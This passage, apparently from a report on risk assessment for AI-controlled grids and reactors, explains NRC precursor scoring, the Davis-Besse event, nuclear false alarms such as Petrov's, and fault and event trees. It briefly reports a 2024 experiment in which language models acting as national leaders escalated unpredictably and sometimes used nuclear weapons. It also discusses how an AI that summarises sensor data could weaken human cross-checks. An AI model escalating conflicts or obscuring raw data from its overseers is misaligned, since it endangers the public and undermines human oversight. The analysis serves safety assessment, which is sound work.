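Hellman thinks an analysis like this might well have grounded Concorde in time. This is easier to say in hindsight, because the tyres were not the only problem. Parts of the rudders and other control surfaces had come off in flight several times, and a 1998 review of the engines found 55 "significant risks". The method adds up the risk from all such chains of events, so the analyst doesn't have to guess which one will lead to a crash first. But it can only include a chain if somebody has noticed it and recorded how often it starts.

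### How the NRC scores reactor events

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has scored near misses at reactors for more than four decades. The catastrophe here is core damage. In 1978 a review group recommended that the NRC make more use of operating data, and the NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the process.

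An event usually enters the programme through a report that federal rules require the plant to file. Idaho National Laboratory checks each report against a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside power, the failure of a safety system or an emergency shutdown with complications. This screens out about 85% of reports. NRC analysts review the rest, and if a simple calculation can't rule out a significant risk, they analyse the event in detail using a computer model of that plant.

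The calculation depends on whether the reactor had to respond to an event, such as a loss of outside power. If it did, the analyst sets the probability of that event to 1, marks any equipment that failed as failed, and leaves everything else at its usual failure probability. The model then gives the conditional core-damage probability, which is the chance of core damage given what had already gone wrong.

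If equipment was broken but nothing called on it, the analyst calculates how much the fault added to the risk while it lasted:

increase in core-damage probability = (core-damage rate with the fault − normal rate) × duration

A fault that raises the rate by 10⁻⁴ per year and lasts three months adds 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. The duration often includes time before anyone noticed the fault. A backup generator that fails its monthly test may have been useless since the last test it passed. If the plant's other generator was down for five days of maintenance that month, the analyst scores those five days with both generators out.

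An event that scores at least 10⁻⁶ is a precursor, although the threshold is higher for some shutdowns so that routine ones don't count. The NRC calls a precursor important at 10⁻⁴ and significant at 10⁻³. A second analyst checks every result, and the plant has 30 days to comment on each precursor.

### Davis-Besse, 2002

In March 2002, workers repairing cracks in a nozzle at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio happened to find a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, it went through more than six inches of steel and left only a thin stainless steel liner that was not designed to hold the pressure. In *Root Cause Analysis of the Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, written for the plant, Wood, McLaughlin and Loehlein (2002) concluded that inadequate inspection had let a leak go unnoticed while acid in the coolant ate away the steel.

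The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimates that the leak probably lasted six to eight years. It also covers two faults that engineers discovered later in 2002. Loose debris and unsuitable paint could have clogged the sump, the basin from which emergency pumps recirculate spilled cooling water. Debris could also have wrecked the high-pressure pumps. The leak and the two faults had existed together for at least a year, so the analysts scored one year of operation.

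Most of the risk came from a single sequence of failures. The analysts estimated a 0.03 chance that the lid would fail that year and cause a large leak, compared with 5 × 10⁻⁶ for a normal plant. After such a leak, they estimated a 0.2 chance that the sump would clog and, if it did, a 0.8 chance that the operators would fail to recover from the clog. Multiplying 0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 gives about 0.005. Including the less likely sequences, the total was 0.006, or about 1 in 170.

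The NRC also ran the model with each fault separately:

| Faults included at Davis-Besse | Increase in core-damage probability over one year |
|---|---|
| Debris in the sump | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| High-pressure pumps | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Damaged lid, with the older estimate for the sump | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| All three | 6 × 10⁻³ |

The combined score is ten times the sum of the separate scores. A clogged sump matters only after a leak, and the damaged lid made a leak thousands of times more likely. An operator that scored each fault separately would have missed most of the risk.

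The score is also quite uncertain because the leak probabilities relied partly on expert judgement. Changing them within a reasonable range moved the result between 0.003 and 0.03. For comparison with the earlier decision to let the plant keep operating, the NRC scored the cracked nozzles alone over six weeks and got 6 × 10⁻⁶. That is a thousand times lower than the final score, partly because the period was shorter but mostly because the calculation left out the cavity and the debris. In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the NRC says it would have shut the plant down if it had known how bad the damage was.

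### Fifty years of scores

The NRC's list of significant precursors contains 57 events since 1969, seven of them at Davis-Besse. The scores of all 57 add up to about 1.06 expected core-damage accidents. One such accident occurred in that period, at Three Mile Island, which is not on the list because it went beyond a near miss.

This match is encouraging, but one accident would be unsurprising for any expected number between about 0.03 and 5.6. Two events also make up two thirds of the total: a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry (0.4) and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco (0.3). The NRC scored the early events in retrospect and thinks the simplified calculations it used until 1992 may have overstated some of their scores.

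About 90% of the total comes from events before Three Mile Island, and no event has reached 10⁻³ since Davis-Besse in 2002. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 74 precursors of any size from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total in the programme's history. An earlier NRC annual report counted 138 in a decade. In 2024 there were 165 event reports, 24 of which needed analysis, and ten precursors.

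Two of the 74 precursors, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the decade's total risk. The number of precursors is a poor guide to the risk, because one more event like those two would add more risk than dozens of smaller ones.

### Scoring the example fleet

The operators of the invented example fleet review three years of handovers and other incidents and find twelve near misses. They score two at 10⁻³ and ten at 10⁻⁴, which adds up to 0.003 expected catastrophes in 150 site-years, or 2 × 10⁻⁵ per site-year. If that rate holds for the remaining 1,350 site-years, Λ is 0.027 and the risk of at least one catastrophe is about 2.7%.

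The estimated rate is a thousandth of the 3/T limit from the same three years, and only about three times the target. Near misses can therefore give a much more useful estimate than a clean record, but only if the scores are right. Chance variation in the number of near misses gives the total a standard error of about half its value. Errors in the scores could matter much more. The remaining risk is 24% if every score is ten times too low, and 0.3% if every score is ten times too high.

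The operators will presumably fix the faults behind these twelve events, but the projection assumes that new faults of similar seriousness will keep appearing at the same rate. This assumption seems reasonable for a fleet that gets a new version of its controller every year, but it may be too pessimistic. If near misses declined at the same rate as handovers do in the power-law forecast, the remaining risk would be about 1.1%.

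### Predicted and actual reactor accidents

Scores come from risk models, so their reliability depends on how well such models predict real accidents. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) compared predictions for nuclear plants with the accident record. Plant analyses typically put the rate of core damage between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. The world's reactors had by then run for 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, so even the higher rate implied only about one accident. There had been three, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or five if each damaged Fukushima reactor is counted separately.

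If the true rate were 10⁻⁴, there would still be an 8% to 19% chance of three or more accidents. The record is therefore only mild evidence against that figure, but strong evidence against an average as low as 10⁻⁵. The gap between the predictions and the record is wider for large releases of radioactivity, where the predictions implied about 0.1 events and there had been at least two. But one of those was Chernobyl, and the predictions covered only light-water reactors, which Chernobyl's was not. Without it, there was one disaster where the models implied a chance of about 10%. Sornette and colleagues also warn against drawing broad conclusions from so few accidents.

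A larger dataset covered 99 nuclear incidents that had killed someone or caused more than $50,000 in damage. Large losses were far more common than the models implied, with incidents costing over a billion dollars about a hundred times as frequent as predicted. The costs had a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance that an incident's cost exceeded S fell roughly as S^(−0.7). Incidents ten times as costly were therefore only about five times as rare.

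They suggest that analysts underestimate how accidents escalate. In their simplified model, an accident has a probability β of getting worse at each step, and each further step does Λ times as much additional damage as the one before. The tail exponent, which was 0.7 in the data, is then:

exponent = |ln β| ÷ ln Λ

The predictions fit β = 0.90 and Λ = 1.05, which gives an exponent of about 2.2. The actual losses fit β = 0.95 and Λ = 1.10, which gives about 0.5, somewhat below the directly measured value. A loss ten times larger is about 145 times as rare with the first pair of values, but only 3.5 times as rare with the second. An analyst judging how likely each step of a near miss was to lead to the next could easily be off by five percentage points, which is the difference between the two values of β.

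Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, expanded the data to 174 incidents. The rate of incidents costing over $20 million began falling in the 1970s, dropped sharply after Chernobyl in 1986, and has since been roughly stable at an estimated 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year. The median cost of an incident also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards.

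The largest losses did not shrink in the same way. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 incidents. After 1980 the tail exponent was about 0.55. With an exponent below 1, the mathematical average loss is infinite unless something caps losses, so the average of past losses is a poor guide to future ones. Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, and the same chance of one at least as costly as Three Mile Island within ten years. They describe the uncertainty in these forecasts as "tremendous".

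If the harm from AI failures is similarly heavy-tailed, an operator can't make catastrophes rare just by defining them more strictly. With an exponent of 0.55, raising the severity threshold for a catastrophe tenfold lowers the rate of catastrophes by a factor of only 3.5.

### Should old and new reactors count together?

Some experts object to these statistics, arguing that no meaningful accident rate exists because the industry learns from its accidents, so each new one happens at a somewhat different kind of plant. The Windscale fire of 1957 encouraged designers to put several barriers between the fuel and the public, and Three Mile Island led to full control-room simulators and risk models for individual plants.

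Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers routinely price risks that change as people learn. They also found almost no difference between the damage distributions for the 1980s and for 1990 to 2014. This supports pooling data to estimate the risk from existing reactors as a group, but it doesn't justify applying the result to a particular plant or a new design. The incident rate also differs by up to a factor of three between regions, and the data include incidents at mines and fuel factories, where no reactor core is at risk.

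Wheatley and colleagues report that specialists in plant risk analysis have a different defence. Many analyses cover only normal operation and faults that start inside the plant, so they were never meant to predict the total number of accidents. That may excuse the analysts, but a lifetime estimate has to include catastrophes from every cause, so an assessor who borrows a rate from such an analysis would have to add the missing causes.

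### Where scoring goes wrong

Missed events make an estimate too low. US plants don't usually have to file a report when one of several redundant safety trains fails, and the NRC's early screening rules often excluded such failures. The NRC therefore thinks its precursor counts for the 1970s and 1980s are probably too low. One of the ten precursors in 2024, a generator failure at the Waterford plant, was identified from an inspection finding and had no event report. Staff can also overlook events already in their files. An abnormal event at a Kansas City hospital in fiscal 2023 was recorded in an NRC database, but nobody identified it as abnormal until July 2025.

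Double counting has the opposite effect. The NRC's models already assume that a backup generator is out for maintenance about 1.5% of the time, or 32 hours in three months. An analyst who adds a real maintenance outage to the model without removing this allowance counts the same risk twice.

Shared faults cause a related problem. If a software fault appears at all 50 sites of the example fleet and scores 10⁻⁴ at each, the scores add up to 0.005 expected catastrophes. But if the fault would trigger at every site at once, the chance of any catastrophe may be only 10⁻⁴, and all 50 would then happen together.

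Scores can also be wrong because the model behind them is wrong. A 1975 study put the chance of a clogged sump at 10⁻⁶ with almost no explanation. A 1989 study used 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the NRC adopted that figure in its models of every US pressurized-water reactor. The figure for Davis-Besse after a large leak was 0.2, which is 4,000 times the NRC's figure. Any earlier near miss in which the sump was the last defence would have received far too low a score. Most of the NRC's plant models also still left out internal fires in 2024, although the Browns Ferry fire has the highest score on the NRC's list. Analysts have to judge the risk of fire separately.

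The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If a developer trains a controller in a simulator and then uses that simulator to score its near misses, the scores will leave out any hazard the simulator lacks, and so will understate the risk in situations the controller was never trained to handle.

Finally, some catastrophes have no visible early steps. A controller might handle every storm well for ten years and then respond disastrously to a combination of readings it has never seen, with no handover or alarm beforehand. The near-miss estimate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the example fleet leaves out such failures. The only operating evidence about them is the clean record, which is consistent with a rate a thousand times higher. The assessor needs some other reason to think these failures are rare, such as a simple safety device that would stop them.

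### What an AI operator would need to log

The NRC's public database, described in *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, lets users sort precursors by plant type, initiating event, affected equipment and how long a fault lasted. An AI operator would need similar fields and several more:

| What to log | Why the score needs it |
|---|---|
| Configuration, inputs, and the controller's commands | To replay the event and link it to the right version |
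| Which safeguards worked, failed or were out of service, and since when | To estimate the remaining steps and find overlapping faults |
| What stopped the event, and how much time or margin was left | To judge how close it came |
| Other sites with the same fault | To avoid treating a shared fault as many independent ones |
| Actual and possible harm, in physical units | To apply the severity threshold |
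| Operating time and demands, including uneventful ones | To turn scores into a rate |
| The score, its assumptions and the model behind it | To score the event again if the model was wrong |

The log should include dangerous commands that a safety monitor blocked, as well as wrong actions that did no harm only by luck. In the Austin school bus incident, for example, an analyst would want to know how often remote staff misidentify a bus, how often the car then drives past, and how often a child is crossing at that moment.

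Harm needs to be measured as well as categorized. Wheatley and colleagues found that the seven-level international scale for nuclear events understates the differences between the worst accidents. Fukushima would need a level of 10 or 11 to match its cost.

The record also includes regular tests of the safeguards. If the example fleet's operators test a safety monitor once a year and it fails a test, they may have to assume that the site ran without protection for up to a year. Monthly tests would reduce that to a month and make it easier to tell which near misses happened while the monitor was broken.

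Someone other than the operator should check the scores, because the operator benefits when they are low. When the NRC moved its scoring programme to its research office in 1998, the commissioners asked that the programme stay independent of licensing. The checker would also need the raw logs for events the operator dismissed, since a wrongly dismissed event never receives a score.

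## What the nuclear weapons record shows

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but warning systems have several times reported attacks that weren't happening. Analysts have treated these false alarms as near misses and used them to estimate the chance of nuclear war, usually at about 1% or 2% a year. These estimates are much less certain than the reactor scores. Anyone with access to the logs can count false alarms, but there is almost no data on the last step, when a person decides whether to believe one and launch.

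### Four incidents

The US warning system of the 1970s used satellites to spot the heat of a missile launch and ground radars to track the missile in flight, so each could check the other. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Senators Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes three levels of response. Duty officers at the command posts first held a missile display conference to work out what the sensors had picked up. If the threat might be real, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers. The last level, a missile attack conference, would have included the president, but none had been held by then.

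On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that ran the warning centre, showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. A simulated attack meant for testing had entered the live display. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) gives the official account. Officers at two other command posts received some sensor data directly, and within a minute they noticed signs that the attack wasn't real. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false in under six minutes. During the alert, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

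Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, disputes this. Software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow sent its simulation to the regular display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. Accounts differ on how far up the warning went. Sources told The New York Times that the warning was not urgent enough to notify top officials. But according to a memoir by Robert Gates, later defense secretary, the national security adviser was a minute away from phoning the president when he learned that the warning was false.

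A faulty chip caused the next scare. At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command showed two missiles heading for the US, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending them messages formatted as attack warnings, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending. Officers concluded that the data were false because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

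After June 3, engineers added software to recognise a repeat of the error, but the software did not immediately identify the error when it returned on June 6, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Bomber crews started their engines again. Hart and Goldwater report that NORAD had been trying to reproduce the fault that day and succeeded. Defense Secretary Harold Brown, however, told President Carter that the suspected chip would not fail again under test.

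The best-known Soviet false alarm came just after midnight on September 26, 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the early-warning centre near Moscow when satellites reported one US missile launch and then four more. An investigation quoted by the National Security Archive later found that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off cloud tops as a launch. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* reports that an alert had already gone automatically to general staff headquarters, and that Petrov judged it false in under five minutes, largely on a guess. According to Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm*, he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. It is not known what his superiors would have done if he had reported a real attack.

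The accounts conflict most over the submarine B-59. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US destroyer crews forced it to surface by dropping practice depth charges, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. A crew member, Vadim Orlov, tells the most famous version in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). In his account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, became furious and wanted to sink the American ships, but calmed down and surfaced after consulting two other officers, one of them Vasili Arkhipov. The National Security Archive calls Orlov's description of an order to ready the torpedo controversial.

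Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, told a different story in a 2012 interview with the National Security Archive. He said Savitsky was on the conning tower, believed war had begun, and called for an urgent dive and for the torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were only signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer. In his own account, Arkhipov plays down how close Savitsky came to firing. Hellman puts the chance that the submarine would have used the torpedo at around 25%, because one of the two officers involved wanted to use it. Anyone scoring the incident has to decide whether Arkhipov's good sense or the blocked stairway prevented a launch, because the two would have very different chances of working again.

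### From false alarm to launch

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates the chance that the US or Russia will mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch what it believes is a counterattack. The estimate starts from publicly available US alarm data for 1977 to 1983. In that period the US held about 1,000 missile display conferences to evaluate possible threats, between 43 and 255 a year. It also held six threat assessment conferences, either none or two a year, and no missile attack conferences.

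Conferences are an imperfect measure of danger. The duty officer called the one on June 3, 1980, partly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Hart and Goldwater list no threat assessment conference for June 6, although the bomber crews started their engines that day too.

The four conferences listed for 1979 and 1980 had four different causes: a falling rocket body, test data, a Soviet training launch and a faulty chip. The rocket body led to a 4 a.m. phone call to Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, about a missile off the coast of Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the call made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes that remained. Fixing the cause of one alarm did not prevent the next, so it is reasonable to project the overall rate forward, at least for a few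 years.

The model is a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to a disaster. Its main routes come to:

yearly rate of mistaken war = Σ (serious false alarms per year × chance that one reaches the leader × chance that the leader launches)

The sum has one term for calm periods and one for crises. In calm periods, officers treat a warning as serious only if both satellites and radar show an attack. The crisis term rests on the assumption that one kind of sensor is enough. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, explained that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radar and political intelligence, and that any two of them could justify high confidence in an attack. In a crisis, political intelligence already points to an attack, so a single faulty sensor could be enough to produce that confidence.

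An ordinary display conference can also become dangerous in a crisis if officers can't explain the alarm in time. If alarms take y minutes on average to resolve and there are w minutes to decide, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved when time runs out is exp(−w/y). Barrett and colleagues' most likely value for y is 3.5. The US would have about 20 minutes after signs of a land-based missile attack, so 0.3% of such alarms would remain unresolved. It would have about three minutes for submarine-launched missiles, so 40% would remain unresolved. Russia would have practically no time to decide.

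Most inputs are ranges rather than single numbers. The probability that a crisis begins in a given year is between 0 and 6%, most likely 2%, and a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. The computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the yearly probability of war and repeats this 10,000 times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The spread of the results shows how much the uncertainty in the inputs matters. The model has two versions: "Danger Calm", in which leaders might believe a false alarm at any time, and "Safe Calm", in which they would believe one only during a crisis.

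| Chance of launch after a false alarm | Danger Calm | Safe Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, per year | 2% | 1% |
| Median, per year | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% interval, per year | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |
| Median, if the rate held for 30 years | 24% | 9% |
| 90% interval, if the rate held for 30 years | 0.6% to 89% | 0.03% to 79% |

Crises occupy less than 0.2% of the time in this model but account for about half of the mean risk in the Danger Calm version. Over 30 years, the intervals range from a small risk of catastrophe to a likely catastrophe.

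The model's weakest input is the probability that a leader would launch in response to a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) gives every probability from 0 to 1 equal weight during a crisis, because no leader is known to have faced a false alarm in those conditions. For calm periods, it uses one case from 1995, when Russia's warning system mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible submarine-launched missile and President Boris Yeltsin did not launch. The resulting average launch probability is one in three.

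Barrett and colleagues find that this decision is one of the most important inputs, along with the time available, the number of threat assessment conferences and the type of missile. Every route to war requires a decision to launch, so the estimated risk is proportional to the probability that leaders would make it. If they would launch in only one such case in 100, the Danger Calm mean would fall from 2% a year to roughly 0.05%. If they always would, it would be about 5%. We can't tell from the alarm data which of these is closer to the truth.

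Other inputs are weak too. The alarm data were already three decades old in 2013, and NORAD had stopped releasing such figures in the mid-1980s. The model also assumes that Russia's system behaves like the American one. The absence of a war does little to check the estimate, because 37 years without one rules out only a risk above 8% a year.

The model is more useful for comparing remedies. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to decide, and the median risk would fall by two thirds in the Danger Calm version and by 90% in the Safe Calm version. A lower rate of false alarms would help less than one might expect, because fewer past alarms also provide less evidence that officers stop them from reaching the leader. The model therefore assigns a higher probability to the next alarm reaching the leader.

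### Estimates for all causes

Hellman estimates the risk of a major nuclear war, by any route, at 1% a year to the nearest power of ten, meaning anywhere from about a third of a percent to 3%. Hellman rejects 10% as too high because the chance of going 66 years without a war would then be only about 1 in 1,000. Hellman also rejects 0.1%, which would mean roughly 1,000 years before a war became likely. At the past rate of one crisis like the Cuban missile crisis every 66 years, the world would go through about 15 of them in that time, and Hellman thinks at least one would probably end in war.

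The lower limit depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. President Kennedy put the odds of war between 1 in 3 and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at 1 in 100. At 1 in 3, 15 such crises would almost certainly include a war. At 1 in 100, the chance is only 14%, and these crises would add 0.015% a year to the risk. If Bundy was right, Hellman's argument does not rule out an annual risk of 0.1%.

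In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2013) retrospectively estimates that the chance of a nuclear war in the 66 years after 1945 was 61%. The estimate combines a 13% chance from crises, 44% from false alarms and other mishaps, and 19% from conventional wars that turn nuclear. Lundgren assigns all the risk to the 44 years of the Cold War, which works out to about 2.1% a year over that period.

Most of the inputs are Lundgren's own judgements, such as a roughly 80% chance of nuclear war if nobody had recognised that the Soviet attack shown on NORAD's screens in 1979 was false. Lundgren weights each mishap by how easily someone could have mistaken it for an attack, and the weights add up to 100. Lundgren counts only one mistake in the whole period, the Petrov alarm, even though Petrov reported it as false. The estimated risk of nuclear war from Cold War mishaps alone is 35% with the Petrov alarm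 and 15% without it. Halving all ten main assumptions lowers the 61% estimate to 16%, and doubling them raises it to 95%.

| | What the estimate covers | Result | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues | False alarms between the US and Russia | 0.9% a year (Danger Calm median) | The leader's launch probability could be anything from 0 to 1 |
| Hellman | All causes | About 1% a year | A crisis as dangerous as Cuba comes about every 66 years |
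| Lundgren | Crises, mishaps and conventional wars | 61% over 66 years | Personal weights for mishaps, with Petrov's alarm as a mistake |

The rough agreement between these figures only weakly confirms them. Barrett and colleagues take their crisis rate from Hellman's earlier work, Lundgren takes Kennedy's and Bundy's odds from the same source, and all three studies rely on many of the same events. The first two results also fit together well only if false alarms cause most of the risk.

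*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes 14 ways in which a nuclear war could start and collects 60 historical incidents, possibly the largest such list, but gives no probability. Experts disagree about how close each incident came to war, and Baum and colleagues think any number would involve too much guesswork.

Hellman's proposal for a serious study of the risk eventually led Congress to order one, according to Johns Hopkins APL. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) warns that its own classes of scenario are incomplete, and that analysts who leave out scenarios they can envision will underestimate the risk. The second volume (2024) endorses chains of conditional probabilities like the ones above, with Bayesian updates after false alarms and missed warnings. This supports the structure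 of these models, but the data about launch decisions are still missing.

### Did the safeguards work, or were they thin?

Officials at the time found the false alarms reassuring. Brown told Carter that the systems had "worked as designed" in 1979 and that people had been able to override the computer's mistake. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the US had been nowhere near starting a nuclear war in June 1980. According to Baum and colleagues, the analyst Bruno Tertrais argues that no incident since the Second World War has come close to starting one.

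Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, draws the opposite lesson. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that the same false alerts could have had far worse results during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, and that officials who blame a 46-cent chip avoid asking how they designed the system. A 2014 study for Chatham House, a British research institute, also argues that many incidents came quite close to nuclear war. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by the GAO, the US government's auditor, blamed the system's many weaknesses on poor management and inadequate computers. In 1985 the GAO reported that the system still used incompatible computers.

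The two sides mostly accept the same events and disagree about a probability that the events barely measure. A calculation in two steps shows the problem:

rate of mistaken war = serious false alarms per year × chance that one gets past the last barrier

The frequency of alarms is fairly well known. The US held six threat assessment conferences in seven years, or 0.86 a year. A pessimist might put the chance that an alarm leads to catastrophe at 1 in 50, and an optimist at 1 in 5,000. The annual risk of catastrophe would then be 1.7% or 0.017%. The chance that all six alarms would end harmlessly is 89% on the pessimist's estimate and 99.9% on the optimist's, so the record gives little reason to prefer either estimate.

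By the 3/T rule, it would take about 150 harmless alarms to rule out the pessimist's figure, or 175 years at this rate. Investigators could learn more by examining the separate checks that make up the barrier. If there are two checks that each fail one time in 70, and they fail independently, both will fail about one time in 4,900, which is close to the optimist's figure. About 210 surprise drills without an error would show that one check fails no more than one time in 70. The drills would also have to test whether tiredness or fear of war makes both checks fail together.

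Judged this way, the incidents give mixed evidence. In 1979 and 1980, several command posts could compare NORAD's warning with data straight from the sensors, which suggests a fairly strong barrier. In 1983, an important part of the barrier was one officer's guess. All six US conferences took place outside a crisis like the one in 1962, so even a perfect record in calm years is weak evidence of how the barrier would perform in a crisis.

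A barrier can also fail by stopping a real warning. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who handled the erroneous data so well could have dealt with a real attack that followed it. Drills therefore need to include scenarios in which the emergency is real, or crews might pass by dismissing every alarm.

### What survivors can observe

A large enough nuclear war could kill the people who would otherwise have recorded it. Baum and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Ćirković and colleagues for the argument that the real risk is therefore higher than the peaceful record suggests. This effect is known as the anthropic shadow.

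Suppose the annual risk of nuclear war is either 2% or 0.1%, and the two are equally likely. The chance of 66 years without a war is 27% at the higher risk and 94% at the lower, so by ordinary Bayesian reasoning, 66 years without one reduces the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 22%. But if a war would have killed everyone, anyone looking back would see no past nuclear war, whichever risk was true. According to the anthropic-shadow argument, the record is then not evidence for either risk, and the probability stays at 50%.

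Critics reply that being alive is itself evidence. The chance that anyone would be alive to look back was only 27% at the higher risk, compared with 94% at the lower risk, and the anthropic-shadow argument leaves out this difference. The philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), also rejects the claim that the record is biased in this way. The two sides disagree about whether people should treat their own existence as something that might not have happened.

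The effect would be smaller for a war that left survivors. In one of Lundgren's scenarios, a war and the famine that follows kill 80% of humanity. If a fifth of potential observers survived each war, 65% of all observers would see a clean record at the higher risk and 99% at the lower. The probability of the higher risk would fall to about 40%, between the two answers above.

For an AI-controlled grid or reactor this hardly matters, because a catastrophe would leave plenty of people to record it. Ordinary survivorship bias is a bigger concern. A company that sells a controller might show buyers the records of every fleet now using it, which would leave out any fleet that shut down after an accident. An assessor should ask for the records of every fleet that has ever used it.

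### From nuclear command to AI control

Nuclear powers have so far promised to keep people in charge of the final decision. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control that decision.

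Partial automation has a precedent in Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union developed in the 1980s in case an attack killed its leaders. If the leaders could not be reached and nuclear weapons were exploding, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to missiles in their silos. Blair was uneasy that so few people were involved in the decision and so much of the process was automated.

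In a 2024 experiment, Rivera and colleagues had five language models act as the leaders of invented countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now old, and the experiment did not test how they respond to false alarms, so it gives no failure rate for an AI in Petrov's position.

The human barrier can weaken even when a person still makes the decision. In 1979 and 1980, officers caught the errors because they could compare NORAD's processed warning with the sensor data. If an AI system showed officers only a single assessment based on all that data, they would still make the decision but could no longer make the comparison. The same could happen in a power station where an AI controller both runs the plant and summarises its condition for the crew.

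The risk also depends on how much time crews have to tell a false reading from a real emergency. Suppose crews in the invented example fleet need four minutes on average. If they have twelve minutes before damage begins, 5% of cases will still be unresolved by then, according to the formula exp(−w/y), where w is the time available and y is the average time needed. If the operator runs the plant closer to its limits and cuts the available time to six minutes, the share rises to 22%. Timed drills would reveal this change, but alarm counts would not.

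An operator who removes the crews entirely has to rescore the past near misses. The example fleet's twelve near misses added up to 0.003 expected catastrophes, and the two worst scored 10⁻³ each. Each of those two scores might combine a 1 in 100 chance that the crew would fail to step in with a 1 in 10 chance that a catastrophe would follow. Without a crew, only the 1 in 10 chance remains, so each event scores 0.1. The total rises to about 0.2, and the risk over the remaining 27 years rises from 2.7% to 84%. The fleet's three years without a catastrophe don't count against this estimate, because the crews were present throughout.

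## Building the estimate from parts

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of an accident by combining the failure probabilities of the parts involved. The NRC's plant models and the fault tree for nuclear war are examples. According to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), the method became prominent during the Apollo space programme. The arithmetic is simple, but the answer depends heavily on whether the parts fail separately or together. In the invented example fleet, a small amount of shared failure makes the fleet miss a target it would otherwise meet comfortably.

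### Event trees and fault trees

An assessment starts with an initiating event, which would lead to a catastrophe if nothing stopped it. An event tree follows that event through each safeguard in turn and branches according to whether the safeguard works. The frequency of a path is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of each branch along the path.

At one site of the example fleet, the initiating event is a dangerous command from the AI controller. This happens 0.2 times per site-year, or once every five years. An automatic limiter should block the command and shut the site down, but it fails one time in 1,000. A human operator then has to notice and step in, and also fails one time in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the tree has three paths:

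| Path (example fleet, invented) | Per site-year | Expected number in 1,500 site-years |
|---|---|---|
| Limiter blocks the command | 0.2 | 299.7 |
| Limiter fails, operator steps in | 0.0002 | 0.3 |
| Both fail, causing a catastrophe | 0.0000002 | 0.0003 |

The lifetime risk is 0.03%, about a thirtieth of what the target allows.

A fault tree works in the other direction, from a failure back to its causes, which it joins with gates. An OR gate means any one cause is enough, so the probabilities roughly add: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ≈ p₁ + p₂. The limiter fails if its sensor gives a false reading (0.0004), its logic is wrong (0.0002) or its valve sticks (0.0004), which totals 0.001. An AND gate means every cause must be present, so the probabilities multiply, but only if the causes are independent. A catastrophe requires both the limiter and the operator to fail, so an AND gate joins the two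 failures.

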